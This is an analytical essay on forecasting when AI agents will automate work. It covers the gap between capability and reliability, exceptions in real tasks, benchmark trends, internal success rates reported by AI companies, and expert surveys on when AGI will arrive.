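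One of these limits comes from the harm mistakes can do. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by repeatedly driving and collecting data, but this took over two decades because developers could not safely put thousands of unsafe cars on the road to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting difference between what a system can do and what it does reliably a "capability-reliability gap" and argue that it has been a major barrier to useful agents. Booking travel is much less dangerous than driving, but mistakes are still serious enough to make it difficult for agents to learn on real customers.

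A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows how testing can miss a problem. The tool seemed accurate when its developer, Epic, tested it, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. This was a flaw in the tool's normal operation, so it is better evidence that tests can mislead than that exceptions are common.

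Another limit, more closely related to exceptions, is that organisations rely on unwritten knowledge, so an agent may have to learn each company's peculiarities separately. Privacy rules can also stop companies from sharing what their agents learn. This part of the argument is strong if most exceptions are specific to one company, because a fix made at one company won't help the others.

The example of electricity has less to do with exceptions. Productivity hardly benefited for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station because factories had to change their layout, training and management to make good use of electric motors, not because the motors failed on unusual cases. AI could therefore spread slowly even if agents handled every exception well, so slow adoption alone does not confirm the argument about exceptions.

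The essay reports that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, but the distinction between trying a tool and relying on it still holds.

Narayanan applied the argument to AI research in his September 2026 note. He expects companies to hand over to AI any task they understand well enough to specify, leaving people with the work between the tasks. He points to programming, where teams that use AI ship new software only moderately faster. Some of the remaining work is handling exceptions, but much of it is deciding what to build and agreeing on it with colleagues.

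*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that benchmarks mislead, that reliability lags behind capability and that institutions slow adoption. But effects that start slowly can still become very large, and the paper argues that the essay understates how large AI's will be.

### The case for faster change

Agents may improve so fast that exceptions delay automation only briefly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the length of tasks agents could complete with 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months for six years. On that trend, if the measured lengths are ten times too long for real work, agents would reach any given length about 23 months later than the measurements suggest. If the lengths are 33 to 41 times too long, as Naam estimated from internal data at OpenAI and Google, the delay is about three years.

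That calculation assumes that AI performance improves as fast on real work as on the benchmark. Naam found that it didn't between June and October 2026, when OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of the benchmark predicted. Four months is a short period, but if the gap keeps widening, adding a fixed delay to the forecast won't correct it.

Companies may also need less reliability from AI agents than from self-driving cars. Many software mistakes are easy to reverse, and when engineers solve an exception, they can copy the solution to every agent. The cars in the table had neither advantage at first, because a crash can't be undone and each developer had only a small fleet to learn from. Forecasts for programming based on the history of self-driving cars are therefore probably too pessimistic, though similar forecasts for surgery or large payments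 may be fair.

Companies can also redesign their work to remove exceptions. Redesigning factories around electricity took decades, but that redesign finally produced the gains from electrification. A new company with no old procedures could organise itself around agents from the start, and its established competitors might have to follow sooner than they would like.

Finally, automation can displace many workers without ever becoming fully autonomous. If an ordinary invoice takes a clerk five minutes and an exception takes 20, the company with 10,000 invoices a month needs about 883 hours of clerks' time without the agent. If the agent escalates exactly the 200 exceptions, clerks need only 67 hours. Even if it misses some exceptions and raises 490 false alarms, the 670 escalated cases take about 223 hours at 20 minutes each, which is 75% less than before. Forecasters who predicted full autonomy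 for this company would be wrong, even though most of its clerical work would disappear.

Not every job divides neatly into automated and human work. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a dataset in which roughly 46% of tasks fall into a "green light" category for automation and a similar share fall into categories where some human involvement is preferable. Companies may also use the savings from automation to do more work instead of employing fewer people.

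*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that active users of OpenAI's agent Codex increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, and a request for a long task doesn't show that the agent completed it. Still, such rapid growth suggests that companies and workers aren't waiting for near-perfect reliability before they use agents at all.

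### Research tasks at OpenAI

Some of the best data on unattended work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. The company estimated how often agents completed the tasks that its researchers gave them without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
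|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely with the type of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Suppose agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If the share of monitoring tasks rose from 20% to 60%, and the rest were coding tasks, the average success rate would rise from 36% to 57% with no improvement in the agents. But researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

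The forecast also depends heavily on how one extends the trend. A straight line would put success on the shorter tasks at 100% in early 2028 and above 100% after that, which is impossible. It is more sensible to extend the odds (the success rate divided by the failure rate), which rose from 0.30 to 0.85 in seven months. If the odds kept growing by the same factor every seven months, success would reach 80% in about August 2027, 90% in early 2028, 99% in mid-2029 and 99.9% in late 2030.

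Those dates deserve little confidence. The odds of success on the longer tasks rose even faster, so the same method predicts that agents will do better at long tasks than at short ones by about the end of 2027. That is unlikely unless researchers choose the long tasks very selectively, so at least one of the trends probably won't continue. The exercise is still useful because it shows that even if agents improve very quickly, someone who needs a 99% success rate should expect to wait more than a year longer than someone who needs 90%.

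An agent that needs help can still be valuable. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, and some researchers complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement.

The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, where "led" means that it completed most of a task from a broad request while people supervised. Anthropic's scale has a higher level, which Narayanan takes to mean full autonomy on a task, and the share at that level was still zero. Someone could cite these figures as evidence that automation is arriving very quickly or that it hasn't begun.

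### What expert forecasters expect

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, gives the results of a survey from April and May. It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is people's performance in 2025.
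- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Assuming this happens before 2100, as judged by a majority of the panel, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) in 2047. The median respondent in each group put the chance of its happening before 2100 at 80%. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of its happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

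Without that assumption, the experts' halfway point is later, around 2057. An overall probability of 50% corresponds to 62.5% of the cases in which AGI arrives before 2100, which falls about midway between 2050 and 2065. The conversion is rough because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.

The survey asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the institute's summary leaves out the answers and gives no reasons for these forecasts, so it doesn't show whether respondents cited reliability. Some individual forecasters do mention reliability. *Hurtling through 2026*, a review of one forecaster's predictions for the year, predicts that weaknesses in reliability and judgement would "bite hard" if an agent tried to organise a project as large as a typical wedding for 100 guests.

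The definition is inconsistent about exceptions. A system could qualify while failing at a tenth of the tasks in every occupation, and those might be the tasks with the most exceptions. It could also outperform a professional on average and still need someone to catch its rare disastrous errors. But a single occupation that is hard to automate would delay the milestone. The 2050 date therefore does not predict when offices will run without people, which could happen earlier in some kinds of work and much later in others.

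Respondents also forecast progress on METR's benchmark. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours, while the median superforecaster said 2028. They may have been too cautious. Experts expected the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos in May, before the survey closed.

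Better benchmark forecasts won't settle the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same scores and still differ by decades about AGI. Its example is Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a founder of the company Mechanize, who disagree about how much benchmarks reveal. Forecasters who think exceptions are common in real work but rare in tests have a reason to side with Erdil, who thinks benchmarks reveal less.

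According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo pushed their AGI forecasts back during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026.

### Adjusting a forecast

A forecaster should start with how much harm a mistake would do, since that determines how reliable an agent must be. In the invoice example, an agent with no human backup broke even when it resolved about half of the exceptions, but it had to resolve a much larger share when errors cost ten times as much. The delay that a forecast adds for exceptions should therefore vary by task. Exceptions are a good reason to expect a long wait before agents work unattended in hospitals, but a much weaker reason to expect one before they write software that a company can test and undo.

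The next adjustment is for companies that stop using their agents. Suppose 10% of all companies adopt an agent each year, and 15% of those using one drop it each year and don't return. After five years, 50% of companies have adopted an agent, but only about 37% still use one. Counting announcements of adoption gives the higher figure. The Spanish robot survey, in which nearly 40% of adopters stopped at least once, shows that the difference can be large. Some companies will try again later with a better agent, so a forecast of current use should be reduced for abandonment but still allow for a recovery.

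Forecasts also need to distinguish assisted work from unattended work. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. That could happen without any job running unattended. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "automated coder" as an AI that the leading AI company would choose over its human software engineers for coding if it could keep only one. This is a good measure of an AI's value, but a company could prefer the AI and still want people to step in when its work goes wrong.

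The question "Will AI automate invoice processing by 2030?" doesn't specify how many companies must automate or how often people may still step in. A better question would ask whether, by the end of 2030, at least a fifth of large American companies will have gone a full year in which people approved, corrected or took over fewer than one in a thousand supplier invoices. Forecasters who give similar answers to the first question might give very different answers to the second, which could be checked in 2031.
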